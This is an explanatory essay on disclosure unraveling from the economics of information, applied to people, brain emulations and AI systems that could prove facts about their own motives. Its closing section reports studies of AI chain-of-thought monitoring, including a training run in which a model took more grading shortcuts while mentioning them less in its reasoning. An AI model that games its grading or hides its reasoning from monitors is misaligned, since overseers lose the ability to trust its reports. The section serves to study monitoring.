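# Disclosure Unraveling When Minds Can Prove Favorable Facts About Themselves

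## What would it mean for a mind to prove one fact and keep the rest private?

Disclosure unraveling is an idea from the economics of information. It concerns anyone who has evidence about themselves that they can reveal or withhold but cannot forge. It predicts that when revealing the evidence is easy, others soon take silence as an admission that it is unfavorable, so nearly everyone reveals it. Economists first worked this out for sellers who know more than their customers about what they sell. It should apply just as well to a mind that could prove something about its own motives.

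Suppose a firm needs someone to hold the keys to its clients' accounts. An applicant offers the firm a proof only that it does not intend to betray its employer. The firm will not learn what the applicant thinks of the manager, why it left its last post or whether it finds the work dull. The applicant is a mind. The word is used loosely here for a person, a brain emulation or an AI system, and does not imply consciousness. The firm is the audience, the party that sees the proof or its absence and acts on it. How loyal the applicant is is the private fact at issue, which economists would call the applicant's type.

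### Talk, deposits and certificates

The applicant could try to reassure the firm by promising, without proof, never to betray anyone. A traitor can make the same promise just as easily, so the firm learns little from it. Economists call this cheap talk. It can be informative when neither side has a reason to lie, as when two drivers agree on which side to pass, but a job interview for a post of trust is close to the worst case for it.

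A costly signal does better. Suppose the applicant deposits $100,000, which the firm keeps if it catches the applicant in a betrayal. If the firm is sure to find out, a loyal applicant expects the money back, while someone who plans to sell the client list for $60,000 would lose money and stays away. But someone with a buyer at $200,000 will still pay the deposit. The signal works only to the extent that it costs disloyal applicants more than loyal ones, and the firm has to guess how much more.

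Verifiable disclosure means showing evidence that its holder can withhold but not fake. One example is a police certificate of a clean criminal record. It costs an honest applicant very little, and a convicted thief cannot get one if the police keep good records. The applicant with the loyalty proof is offering the same kind of evidence about a motive.

### What the audience learns from a narrow proof

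Ordinary certificates tend to reveal more than the reader needs. The police certificate, for example, probably also carries a date of birth and an address. A narrow proof establishes one statement and reveals nothing else. Cryptographers have known for decades that such proofs are possible. Fortune (2023) traces them to a 1985 paper by Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, which gave the first theory of what they called zero-knowledge proofs.

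King's College London's *Handout 6 (Zero-Knowledge Proofs)* gives an everyday example of why someone would want a zero-knowledge proof. Two friends are doing a crossword. One has solved a clue and wants to convince the other of this, but revealing the answer would help the other fill in the rest of the grid.

How the trick can work at all is easier to see with colored balls, a standard illustration. One ball is red and one is green, and a color-blind friend doubts that they differ. He takes one in each hand, puts both behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Someone who sees color can tell him every time whether he swapped. A bluffer has to guess, and is right half the time, so the chance of bluffing through 20 rounds is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. The friend ends up convinced that the balls differ, and he still has no idea which one is red. He can't easily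 pass his conviction on, either. A film of the 20 rounds would persuade nobody, since the two of them might have agreed on the swaps beforehand. (Some zero-knowledge proofs consist of a single message instead of a conversation. That is handier for an employer with a thousand applicants, but the employer may then be able to show the message to others.)

Cryptographers set three requirements for such a procedure. An honest prover must convince the audience of a true statement, a cheat must have only a tiny chance of convincing them of a false one, and the audience must learn nothing beyond the fact that the statement is true.

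The job applicant would have to prove that a certain test program, run on their stored mental state, gives the answer "no plan to betray". The firm would see the program, the answer, and some kind of digital fingerprint that ties the answer to this applicant and not a stand-in, but it would never see the mental state. The firm might also want to hide its test so that applicants can't rehearse for it, which is possible in principle. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review places zero-knowledge proofs within secure computation, a field whose methods let several parties compute something together without revealing their inputs to one another.

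The mathematics guarantees only that the program gave that answer, not that the program can detect plans to betray. Nobody yet has a test of intentions good enough to rely on this heavily.

A proof that reveals "nothing else" still reveals everything that follows from the statement proved. If "betray" includes reporting the firm's crimes to the police, then an applicant who proves that it will not betray the firm also proves that it will not be a whistleblower, which a dishonest employer might care about more.

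Whoever holds the secret decides whether to give the proof. The friend with the balls cannot get a demonstration from someone who won't play. The firm can ask for a proof, but the applicant can refuse, and the firm cannot run its test on a mental state it does not have.

### Which minds, and why digital ones might be easier to inspect

For people, the evidence would have to come from devices that read the brain. Researchers have used brain scans and electrodes to decode some mental imagery and silent speech. They have also asked patients who seemed to be in a vegetative state to imagine playing a sport or moving about a familiar place. In some of these patients, the same brain areas became active as in healthy volunteers. Brain activity can therefore be evidence of what someone is thinking even when they cannot speak or move. But these methods are still far from detecting a long-term intention,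 such as a plan to rob an employer in three years.

A brain emulation, or em, is a computer model that closely mimics the signals in one particular human brain. No one has made one yet. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) uses standard economics and other sciences to analyze a future society made up mostly of ems, and much of the thinking about minds that can prove facts about themselves comes from writing about ems. The same ideas apply to AI systems, which already exist, because their whole minds are also stored as data on a machine.

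Carl Shulman (2010) explained in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that every copy of a saved em starts with the same motives and loyalties, so an examiner can put copies through exhaustive psychological tests, place them in staged situations, and watch the software directly as it runs. An employer who would get one interview and some references from a human applicant could run ten thousand interviews with an em, each with a copy that has no memory of the others.

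This method has at least two weaknesses. Copies diverge once they have different experiences, so a result obtained on Monday's saved state may not hold for the copy that has been at work until Friday. Shulman proposed that copies consent to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh copy of the tested state. That keeps the evidence current, but most minds we know of would refuse such terms. Staged situations also have a problem, which Hanson mentions as though it were an advantage. Ems who find themselves in unusual circumstances will suspect a simulation and be especially loyal for that reason. This may please an employer who wants loyal staff, but an employer who wants to know whether they are loyal learns only how they behave when they think someone is checking.

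It also matters who holds the data. A person's brain stays with the person, but the company that runs an AI system holds the system's files and could have them tested without asking it. The system is therefore free to refuse only if someone grants it that freedom.

### Inspectors that forget

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2023) approach privacy as a problem of law enforcement. Once minds can exist in computers, someone can create, imprison or mistreat them inside a privately owned machine with no outward sign. An AI might even create conscious beings within its own thoughts and abuse them there. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society will need to govern what happens on any hardware able to house such minds, including private computers, which on its face would justify total surveillance.

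They propose an inspector that is itself a digital mind. It would inspect everything on the machine, report whether criminal activity is under way, and then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code might be open, so that all parties could check how it works. A human inspector who has read someone's diary cannot forget it at will and can offer only an unverifiable promise not to gossip, whereas a digital inspector could return to the state it was in before it arrived.

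Shulman had sketched an earlier version of this design thirteen years before, for treaties between countries that distrust each other. Monitoring teams with members from each side would inspect everyone for violations. They could send only short public messages, to keep them from smuggling out secrets in code, and they would regularly revert to saved states. Each country could then let the monitors in without much fear that what they saw would help an enemy plan an attack.

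Open code makes the inspector easier to trust, but the owner of the computer also has to know that the published code is the code that ran, and that the deletion took place. If the inspector is as complicated as a mind, a flaw could go unnoticed even in published code. Bostrom and Shulman raise this worry about a related device, an AI that two rivals build together to enforce a treaty. The plan fails if one side can hide a trapdoor that the other is not skilled enough to find. They also warn that cryptography may make some things easier to hide in the digital world, citing Ben Garfinkel's *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (2021). Techniques for computing on confidential data, which Garfinkel covers, could hide crimes as well as harmless private information.

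A system somewhat like the inspector was nearly released on ordinary phones. In 2021 Apple announced software that would compare users' photos, on the phone itself, with known images of child abuse, and would alert the company only when an account had enough matches. Apple dropped the plan the following year. Many critics worried about security, fearing that governments would add other images to the list. Some people would have objected even if the software had worked perfectly, because they did not want their own phones to search them. The same objection applies to the inspector. It may keep a mind's secrets very well, but an audit is not voluntary, and a mind that cares about deciding who looks inside it gains nothing from the fact that the inspector retains little of what it sees.

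### Safes that answer one question

Hanson suggests that ems, or brain emulations, could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activation. He expects them to allow this among close teammates and to use software to hide their feelings from outsiders.

Ems can use a safe to deal with people they trust less. Two ems each make a short-lived copy, the copies go into a sealed space together, and a single bit comes out, a yes or a no. This lets one em show another that the second would agree if it knew what the first knows. Hanson's blog post *Bits Of Secrets*, which calls the device a box, gives the example of persuading an associate not to go to a party because an ex of theirs will be there. If you give the reason, the associate also learns that the ex is in town and on good terms with the host, but without a reason they may not trust you.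 So copies of you both enter the box, your copy explains everything, and your associate's copy decides. The box is then wiped with both copies in it, and the originals learn only the yes or no.

Such a box could still leak, and *Bits Of Secrets* suggests some precautions. If the box also reported how confident the associate's copy was, or how long the talk took, that copy could use the extra output to leak more of the secret. So the box should run for a standard time and return one bit. If the copies looked something up, traces of the search might show afterwards, so access to outside sources should be standard and unobservable. Your copy might also use the privacy of the box to threaten the other one, so Hanson would add an independent judge who is hard to hurt and can make the box return "void".

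The job applicant could use a safe too. A copy of the applicant and a copy of the firm's recruiter go in, the recruiter's copy examines whatever it likes, and only "hire" or "don't hire" comes out. The large advantage over a zero-knowledge proof is that nobody has to write a program in advance to detect disloyalty, because the recruiter's copy can use its own judgment. One drawback is that both sides must trust the safe, whereas a zero-knowledge proof requires them to trust mathematics. The safe also works only for minds that can be copied and erased and don't object to it, which excludes humans.

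Together, these proposals promise a fairly attractive form of mental privacy. A mind would be able to earn trust on one point without revealing the rest of itself. Where it has the choice, as with the narrow proof and the safe, it could also decline to reveal anything.

But suppose the applicant declines. The firm cannot see into its mind, but it knows the applicant had an easy and harmless way to prove its loyalty and did not use it. The applicant may have a decent reason. It might object to having anyone examine its motives, or it might be willing to report a crime if it found one and know that this counts as betrayal. The firm cannot tell these reasons from a plan to empty the accounts. *Bits Of Secrets* describes a milder form of this problem when it notes that merely suggesting the box, instead of giving your reasons, could be a useful clue to the other side. A refusal is also a clue,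 and no box can hide it from the firm. The applicant can still say no, but the firm can draw its own conclusions and hire somebody else.

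## Why does silence become bad news when proof is possible?

When an applicant could prove its loyalty but chooses not to, the firm should think worse of it. Economists have worked out exactly how much worse in a simple case. If the proof is free and the firm knows the applicant has it, the firm should conclude that the applicant is as disloyal as an applicant can be.

The firm doesn't need a suspicious temperament to get there. It only has to think through what better applicants would have done.

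### Five minds and a falling price

In a simple example, five minds want the same sort of job, and their trustworthiness scores on a scale from 0 to 100 are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Each mind knows its own score and can prove it for free. The firm knows the five scores but not which mind has which. It pays each mind a daily wage in dollars equal to the score it expects that mind to have.

If nobody proves anything, the firm expects a score of 50 from everyone and pays everyone $50. The minds with 75 and 100 would get more by showing their scores, so they do, and the firm pays them $75 and $100. The mind with 50 has no reason to show its score yet.

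But the firm now knows that the three silent minds have scores of 0, 25 and 50, which average 25, so it pays a silent mind only $25. The mind with 50 therefore proves its score. The remaining scores, 0 and 25, average 12.5, so the mind with 25 proves its score too. Only the mind with 0 is left, and the firm will pay it nothing whether it proves its score or stays silent.

The mind with a score of 25 is worse off. It used to earn $50 a day without revealing its score, and now it must show its employer the score to earn even $25. It never wanted to disclose, but once the better minds had done so, staying silent would have earned it even less. The mind with a score of 50 still earns $50 a day, but its score is no longer private.

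The firm pays out $250 a day before and after, so the proofs only move $75 from the two lowest scorers to the two highest. (A real firm would gain something, since it could now give the keys to the mind that scored 100 rather than the one that scored 0.) A mind that had not yet learned its own score would expect $50 a day with or without the proof, so if it cared at all about privacy, it would prefer that the proof did not exist.

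The rounds are only a way of doing the arithmetic. A firm that can follow the reasoning to the end would offer nothing to the first silent applicant it met. The same is true if there is only one applicant, whose score is equally likely to be any of the five, because the firm compares that applicant with the others it might have been.

### Used cars and oranges

The idea grew out of a problem George Akerlof described in 1970, in which buyers of secondhand cars cannot tell good cars from bad ones, which Americans call lemons. Buyers offer a price based on average quality, so the owners of the best cars refuse to sell. The average quality of the cars on sale then drops, and the price drops with it.

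Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, pointed out that the owners of good products can get a certificate instead of leaving the market. Using examples from the labor market, he found that certification "unravels from the top down". The arithmetic is much like Akerlof's, except that the best sellers leave the uncertified group rather than the market.

*Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) examines disclosure in company takeovers, where the law may require a bidder to state why it wants the shares. It also introduced the standard illustration, a crate of oranges, which the law professor Scott Peppet retells in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). A crate holds up to 100 oranges, and the buyer can't open it before shipping it home, because the fruit would rot on the way. The seller may keep quiet about the number of oranges but faces stiff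 penalties for lying about it. A seller with 100 oranges will say so, because the buyer would otherwise group them with sellers who have fewer. The seller with 99 then has the most oranges of those still silent, and discloses for the same reason. The same reasoning applies to each seller in turn, down to the one with a single orange.

The buyer of the oranges has no proof at the moment of sale, but can trust the seller's word because the buyer will count the oranges later and can punish a lie. So a mind might not need a device that reads its motives if the audience could be sure of finding out the truth afterwards. Loyalty is often harder to check than a count of oranges, because an employee who copies a client list carefully may never be caught.

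### Why no group can stay silent together

The example becomes more general if scores can take any value from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and the audience again pays the score it expects. Jiang's *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides, uses the same numbers for a manager selling a company. Silence is worth 1/2 at first, then 1/4, then 1/8, and less than 1/1000 by the tenth valuation.

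There is also a direct proof that needs no rounds. The audience can't tell silent minds apart, so it must pay them all the same amount, s. Any mind that scores above s does better by disclosing, and any mind that scores below s does better by keeping quiet, so s is also the disclosure threshold. The silent minds then have scores spread evenly between 0 and s, with an average of s/2. An audience that pays what it expects must therefore pay s/2 for silence, and s can equal s/2 only if s is 0.

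This argument doesn't require scores to be equally likely. In any group whose members differ, the best member is above the average. If such a group stays silent, the audience treats each member as average, so the best member would gain by proving their score. A silent group can therefore last only if all its members have the same score, and the same reasoning shows that this score must be the lowest possible. Economists call it pooling when different types behave alike and the audience can't tell them apart, so the argument rules out pooling on silence.

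A mind may gain very little by leaving the silent group. Suppose that 99 minds out of 100 score a perfect 1 and the other scores 0. If all of them stay silent, each is valued at the average of 0.99, so a perfect mind gains only 0.01 by proving its score. It will still do so if proof is free, and once all the perfect minds have done so, the remaining mind's valuation falls from 0.99 to 0. If proof took even a little money or effort, all 100 could stay silent, so the theory depends heavily on proof being free.

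In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) restated the argument as a game between a salesman and a buyer. The salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer decides how much to buy, and the salesman earns a commission. Milgrom's proof of full disclosure, which he considered essentially the same as one by Grossman, can be checked on the five minds. Each mind can guarantee itself a payment equal to its score by disclosing that score, so none will accept less, and together they will get at least $250. But a firm that pays what it expects each mind to be worth can't, on average, pay more than their total worth, which is also $250. So no mind can get more than its score.

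The firm could resolve to pay everyone $50 and ignore all proofs. Nobody would then offer one, so the firm would never have to disregard one. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. Milgrom thought it unreasonable to expect a buyer to ignore precise information, so he used a stricter test, sequential equilibrium, which requires the buyer to respond in its own interest to any report, even an unexpected one. Only full disclosure passes this test. In that outcome, the buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavorable, an attitude Milgrom described as "extreme skepticism."

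A firm that could truly bind itself to ignore proofs would protect every mind's privacy. But it would want to break that commitment as soon as somebody offered it proof of a favorable fact.

### Proving only part of the truth

In the examples of the oranges and the five minds, the only choice is between telling everything and telling nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, also allowed statements that are true but vague. He imagined a box that could hold from 0 to 100 apples. He argued that if the label reads "at least six", customers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more.

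The same reasoning applies when a mind proves only that its score is one of several values, such as 0.3, 0.6 or 0.7. If the score were 0.7, the mind would have proved exactly that, and if it were 0.6, it would at least have ruled out 0.3. So the score must be 0.3. Grossman showed that the lowest value is always the right inference, using an argument about any two qualities that sellers might describe in the same words. Customers would pay the same price for both, so if that price is right on average, it is too low for the better product. The seller of the better product would therefore have stated its quality exactly to get a higher price.

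This result undermines one of the more attractive uses of a narrow proof. A mind with a score of 0.62 might like to prove only that it scores at least 0.5 and keep the rest private. The proof itself would reveal nothing more, but the audience also sees which statement the mind chose to prove. If proving "at least 0.6" would have been just as easy, the audience infers that a mind that proved only "at least 0.5" probably couldn't prove more. So the mind with 0.62 proves 0.62, and the audience learns its exact score. The mind could keep its exact score private if only one statement were available to prove, for instance because the whole trade used a single pass mark.

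Milgrom found that some information can stay hidden when a buyer can take in only a few pieces of data. Suppose a mind has twenty test results and the firm will read only three. In one equilibrium, the mind shows its best three, and the firm assumes that each of the other seventeen is no better than the weakest one it has read. The firm never learns how bad they are. This gives the mind some privacy, though a modest amount, and it depends on the reader's limits. An employer that used software to read applications could ask for all twenty.

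### Why nobody has to order it

Grossman wrote when there was much interest in laws requiring sellers to disclose particular facts. He distinguished these from laws against lying. In his model, a law against lying is enough, because sellers who can't deceive customers and can disclose for free will disclose everything without being required to.

If the five minds can lie, all of them claim a score of 100, the firm ignores the claims, and everyone gets $50. Their scores stay private because no mind can credibly reveal its own. Unraveling requires only evidence that the minds cannot fake. If that evidence is a cryptographic proof, even the law against lying is unnecessary.

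Nobody orders the minds to reveal their scores, and the firm never even asks. The mind with 100 wants only a fair wage and means no harm to the mind with 25. Every mind is already free to refuse, so a rule confirming that right wouldn't change the outcome.

Full disclosure can occur even without good minds competing against bad ones. Grossman thought it fairly obvious that good sellers in a competitive market will try to stand out, so he considered a seller with no competitors, whose customers have never bought from it before and never will again. He chose this case because such a seller has the most to gain by misleading its customers, and he found that it still discloses everything. An AI system that was the only one of its kind would be in the same position.

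Rival informants matter when the audience is less capable. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition among people who want to sway a decision brings out the truth, as many believe it does in courtrooms. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker thinks strategically and knows which facts are relevant and what each party wants, but that it is not generally enough if the decision-maker lacks this understanding. For example, a firm that has never heard of loyalty proofs doesn't know to be suspicious when none is offered.

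Grossman also considered sellers whose evidence would cost too much to show or check, but who can offer a warranty. If a seller promises to cover the full cost of any breakdown, the customer no longer cares how likely a breakdown is. If a seller offers less than that, customers should suspect that it knows its product is likely to break down. In Grossman's equilibrium, every seller offers a full warranty, whatever the quality of its products, and sellers of bad products pay out more often.

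Minds could use this as an alternative to disclosure. If a mind fully insured its employer against betrayal, it could keep its score private, and the firm would have no reason to ask for it. Like the deposit, though, the insurance works only if the firm notices the betrayal, and few applicants could cover the whole loss if the job is to guard other people's money.

### Toads and blushes

The economist Robert Frank brought this reasoning closer to minds in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), where he called it the full disclosure principle. As Peppet quotes him, once some people benefit from revealing a favorable trait, "others will be forced to disclose their less favorable values." One of his examples is toads, which judge a rival's size in the dark by the depth of its croak. Even a smallish toad croaks, because the others would assume it was very small if it stayed quiet.

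Frank mainly wanted to explain why people have emotions that seem to work against them. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarizes his proposal that emotions act as commitment devices. Guilt, for instance, can keep someone from cheating even when they calculate that they would gain from it. A person prone to guilt is therefore a good business partner, but the trait helps them find partners only if others can see it. Blushing and changes in the voice are useful signs because they are hard to produce on purpose. Once people look for such signs, showing none starts to count against a person.

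Facial expressions are not quite verifiable disclosure, because most are involuntary, like a blush, and a good actor can fake a fair amount of warmth. Deciding whether to be seen at all is more like the choice the five minds face. Someone who insists on arranging a large loan entirely by email, when everyone else is happy to meet, will raise some doubts. A mind that can prove facts about itself would have this choice for each separate fact, and the audience could draw a conclusion from each refusal.

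### What the result depends on

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, reviewed the evidence from markets for ordinary goods and services and concluded that unraveling often does not occur. Since the proof is valid, some of its assumptions must often be false. Jiang names two of them, that disclosure is free and that the audience knows the other side is informed. The example's set-up assumes several more, and the full list has six.

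1. Proof is possible and free. The mind has reliable evidence of its score, and showing it costs nothing in money, effort or discomfort at being known. Economists have disagreed about how reliable the evidence must be. *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* disputes an argument by De and Nabar (1991) that imperfect certificates prevent types from separating fully.

2. The audience knows that the mind has the proof. Otherwise a mind with a bad score can pass for one that has no evidence to show. Milgrom noted that his model takes this to an extreme, since the buyer can in effect check even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

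3. Each type can show exactly what it is. Harbaugh and To (2017), in *False Modesty*, trace a version of this condition to work by Okuno-Fujiwara and colleagues in 1990, which requires a separate verifiable message for each type. Proof of "at least 75" is as good as proof of 75, since the audience will assume the minimum. The trouble comes when the best proof available to a mind with 75 is one that a mind with 50 could also give.

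4. Everyone agrees which types are better. Milgrom gave a strict meaning to part of this. One piece of evidence is more favorable than another if it leaves people with a higher opinion of the quality in question, whatever they believed beforehand. But people must also want the same quality. A would-be whistleblower who doesn't know whether the firm is honest can't tell whether that fact is worth proving.

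5. The audience draws the skeptical inference. If the firm naively went on paying $25 for silence, the minds with 50, 75 and 100 would still disclose, but the mind with 0 could keep quiet and collect $25 a day. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, regard this as a strong assumption about ordinary customers and tested it in the laboratory.

6. Nothing punishes telling. There is no law against disclosure, no custom that makes it rude, and no suspicion of those who volunteer good news. Harbaugh and To show that suspicion of this last kind can be reasonable. If the audience already has some information of its own about a mind, then a mind that is eager to prove its merits may look as though it fears what the audience has heard.

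## Can any mind prove what it intends?

The five minds could prove their scores because the example gave them a perfect test. No real test of intentions is close to perfect. Polygraphs, brain scanners and programs that read an AI system's internal activity mostly do better than guessing, and a few do very well in the laboratory. But an employer who relied on any of them would still have to take a lot on trust.

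An applicant who wants to prove that it does not plan to betray the firm must establish four things. First, the test read its intentions correctly. Second, those intentions will last, since an applicant who is loyal in March may be offered a lot of money for the client list in April. Third, they will govern what the applicant does, since people who join a gym sincerely intending to go often don't. Fourth, the mind that took the test is the one that will do the job, which an employer can usually take for granted with people but not with software.

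*Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading* (Mecacci and Haselager, 2017) distinguishes traits, which are fairly permanent dispositions such as self-control, from a person's mental states at a particular moment. Loyalty is closer to a trait, while having no plan to steal is a state, and the firm would like to know about both. The paper also distinguishes a method's accuracy, or how often it identifies a mental state correctly, from its reliability, or how well its results hold up over time and across people. A scanner could be right about nearly everyone it scans today and still give the firm little information about those people next year.

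### Lie detectors and brain scans

A polygraph records breathing, pulse, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. It detects only a general bodily reaction that goes with strong emotion, so a frightened honest person can look like a liar. In 2003 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the experiments. In the typical laboratory study, a randomly chosen liar had a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen truthful person about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for field studies was 89%, which the council thought was probably too high. These studies asked about specific incidents, such as a theft. The loyalty proof is a screening test, like those given to employees, where nothing has happened yet and the questions are vaguer. The council expected polygraphs to do worse at screening employees than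 at investigating specific incidents.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in the brain, which seems closer to the lie itself. In a 2005 experiment, volunteers took either a ring or a watch and then lied about which. The researchers identified the lie correctly for 28 of 31 people. Some of the same researchers tried a more realistic mock crime in 2009. They identified all nine culprits from the scans but cleared only five of the fifteen innocent volunteers. In 2011 another group reached 100% accuracy with cooperative volunteers, but 33% with volunteers who had learned a simple way to interfere with the scan. In all these experiments, the volunteers had been asked to lie, and about things that hardly mattered to them.

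One defendant has tried to use such a scan to prove an intention in an American court. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, owned companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, and prosecutors accused him of overbilling public health insurance. To convict him, they had to show that he meant to defraud, and he said he had misunderstood the billing codes. He hired Cephos, a company that sold fMRI lie detection, to scan him while he answered questions about his billing. One scan indicated that he was truthful about one kind of billing, and another indicated that he was lying about a second kind. The head of Cephos attributed the second result to tiredness and scanned him again with shorter questions. This time the scan indicated that he was truthful.

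The trial judge excluded the scans, and in *United States v. Semrau* (2012) the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit agreed. Nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory. Semrau was also older than the volunteers in the studies, and the events had happened years earlier. The head of Cephos conceded that the scans could not show whether any particular answer was true, only whether Semrau had been truthful overall. So even a scan that worked perfectly could not have proved the one fact at issue, that he had not meant to defraud.

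The appeals court also objected that Semrau had arranged the scans without telling the prosecutors. If every scan had gone badly, he could have kept quiet, and nobody would have drawn a conclusion from his silence because nobody would have known about the scans. A favorable result is weaker evidence when the person showing it could choose whether to show it and how many times to try.

Brain decoding has improved a lot since then, though not mainly at reading intentions. In August 2025 a Stanford group reported that it could decode sentences that people with severe paralysis imagined saying. The system used electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement, and it got up to 74% of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. The group also made the decoder ignore inner speech until the person thought of a password, which it recognized more than 98% of the time. Later that year a Japanese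 researcher used fMRI to produce written descriptions of videos that people were watching. The descriptions were accurate enough to pick the right video out of a hundred about half the time.

Both methods decode what is in someone's mind at the moment. A person who imagines saying "I will never steal from you" could be lying in their inner speech as easily as out loud. Researchers have studied intentions in easier cases. In a 2007 experiment, volunteers secretly decided whether to add or subtract two numbers they were about to see, and the researchers could tell which from brain scans about 70% of the time. That intention had two possible values and lasted a few seconds. A long-term plan may not be active in the brain at all during the scan.

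### What passing a 90% test proves

Suppose, generously, that a test passes 90% of safe minds and fails 90% of dangerous ones. Suppose also that one mind in 100 is dangerous and 1,000 minds take the test.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 891 | 99 | 990 |
| Dangerous | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 892 | 108 | 1,000 |

A mind that passes has a 1 in 892 chance of being dangerous, down from 1 in 100. That is a real improvement, but most of the reason to trust such a mind is that 99% of the minds were safe to begin with. Whether 1 in 892 is good enough depends on the job. A firm that hires 892 of these minds to hold its clients' keys should expect one of them to be a thief. If the firm instead hires one mind and makes 892 copies of it, the copies are probably all honest, but there is a 1 in 892 chance that they are all thieves.

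Failing the test doesn't prove that a mind is unsafe, since 99 of the 108 minds that fail are safe. The National Research Council did a similar calculation for 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A fairly good polygraph, set to catch eight of the ten, would also flag 1,598 innocent people.

Even a test this unreliable can cause unraveling. If the test is free and everyone knows that everyone can take it, the minds that pass will show their results, and the minds that show nothing will be the 108 that failed. The firm should then put the chance that a silent mind is dangerous at 9 in 108, or about 8%. That is some 74 times the risk of a mind that passed, so a sensible firm will hire only from the minds that passed, even though most of the silent ones are harmless. In the example with five minds, by contrast, silence meant that a mind was the worst possible type.

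The figures also assume that each mind takes the test only once. If minds can take it three times and show only their best result, and the errors are random, a dangerous mind will pass at least once with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The risk after a pass then rises to about 1 in 366. If the errors instead occur because some dangerous minds are good at hiding, requiring three passes in a row won't help, since those minds will pass every time.

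### Reading an AI system

An AI system looks like a much better subject, since examiners can watch the software run and repeat tests on fresh copies, as they could with an em. The main difficulty is interpreting what they observe.

Many models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they answer, and this text is the closest thing anyone has to a readable record of a model's motives. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that the method misses some misbehavior and might not last. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final outputs.

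But a model's written reasoning can leave out what led to its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to exam questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have found a plausible argument that was not the reason for the answer.

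In October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a more worrying case, which Google found in one of its own training runs. The run penalized a small experimental model for taking shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn a good grade without doing the task properly. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted at length in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

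If the signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have thought it was becoming more honest. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, so the penalty on the reasoning itself probably caused the drop in mentions.

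This was one small run, and it had nothing to do with hiring. But unraveling would create the same pressure. If employers chose AI systems by how innocent their reasoning looked, every developer would have a motive to deliberately train for that appearance, and the evidence would get worse because people relied on it. A police certificate doesn't have this problem, because the police keep the records and the applicant can't rewrite them.

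The evidence seems to be weakening even without such pressure. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two properties that make written reasoning less useful to a monitor. The first is how much a model can work out without writing anything down. This ability improves as models get better at predicting ordinary text, the goal of the first stage of training, and with some changes to a model's design. The second is how well a model can control what its written reasoning contains. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can increase this control, as can training on text that other models wrote. The researchers acknowledge that both properties are indirect measures, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

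Eight months earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI had reported more encouraging results. It found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that further training and longer thinking made them worse at it. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have very strong control, which nobody knew when it came out because the test didn't exist yet. A certificate of good character would have the same weakness, because it could only cover the ways of hiding things that somebody has thought to test for.

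The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before release, found a similar trend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, says the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did.

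Some evidence points the other way. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that makes written reasoning more informative about what a model will do. The method does not use a monitor's verdicts as feedback, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. It worked on models whose reasoning other training had degraded, and it also improved predictions about undamaged models on three sets of safety tests. If this holds up in the largest models, the decline is partly the developers' choice. A developer who wanted its system to be able to prove things about itself could train it to be readable, and a developer who didn't do so would need to explain why.

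Researchers can also skip the written reasoning and read a model's internal activity. They record the activity during honest and deceptive answers, then train a simple program, called a probe, to tell the two apart. In early 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tried this on one of Meta's Llama models. The probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in the test sets when it was set to raise false alarms in 1% of ordinary conversations. This is much better than the polygraph's performance, but Apollo did not consider it good enough for a robust defense. Later that year, researchers who assembled a wider collection of lies found that existing detectors consistently missed some kinds of lies.

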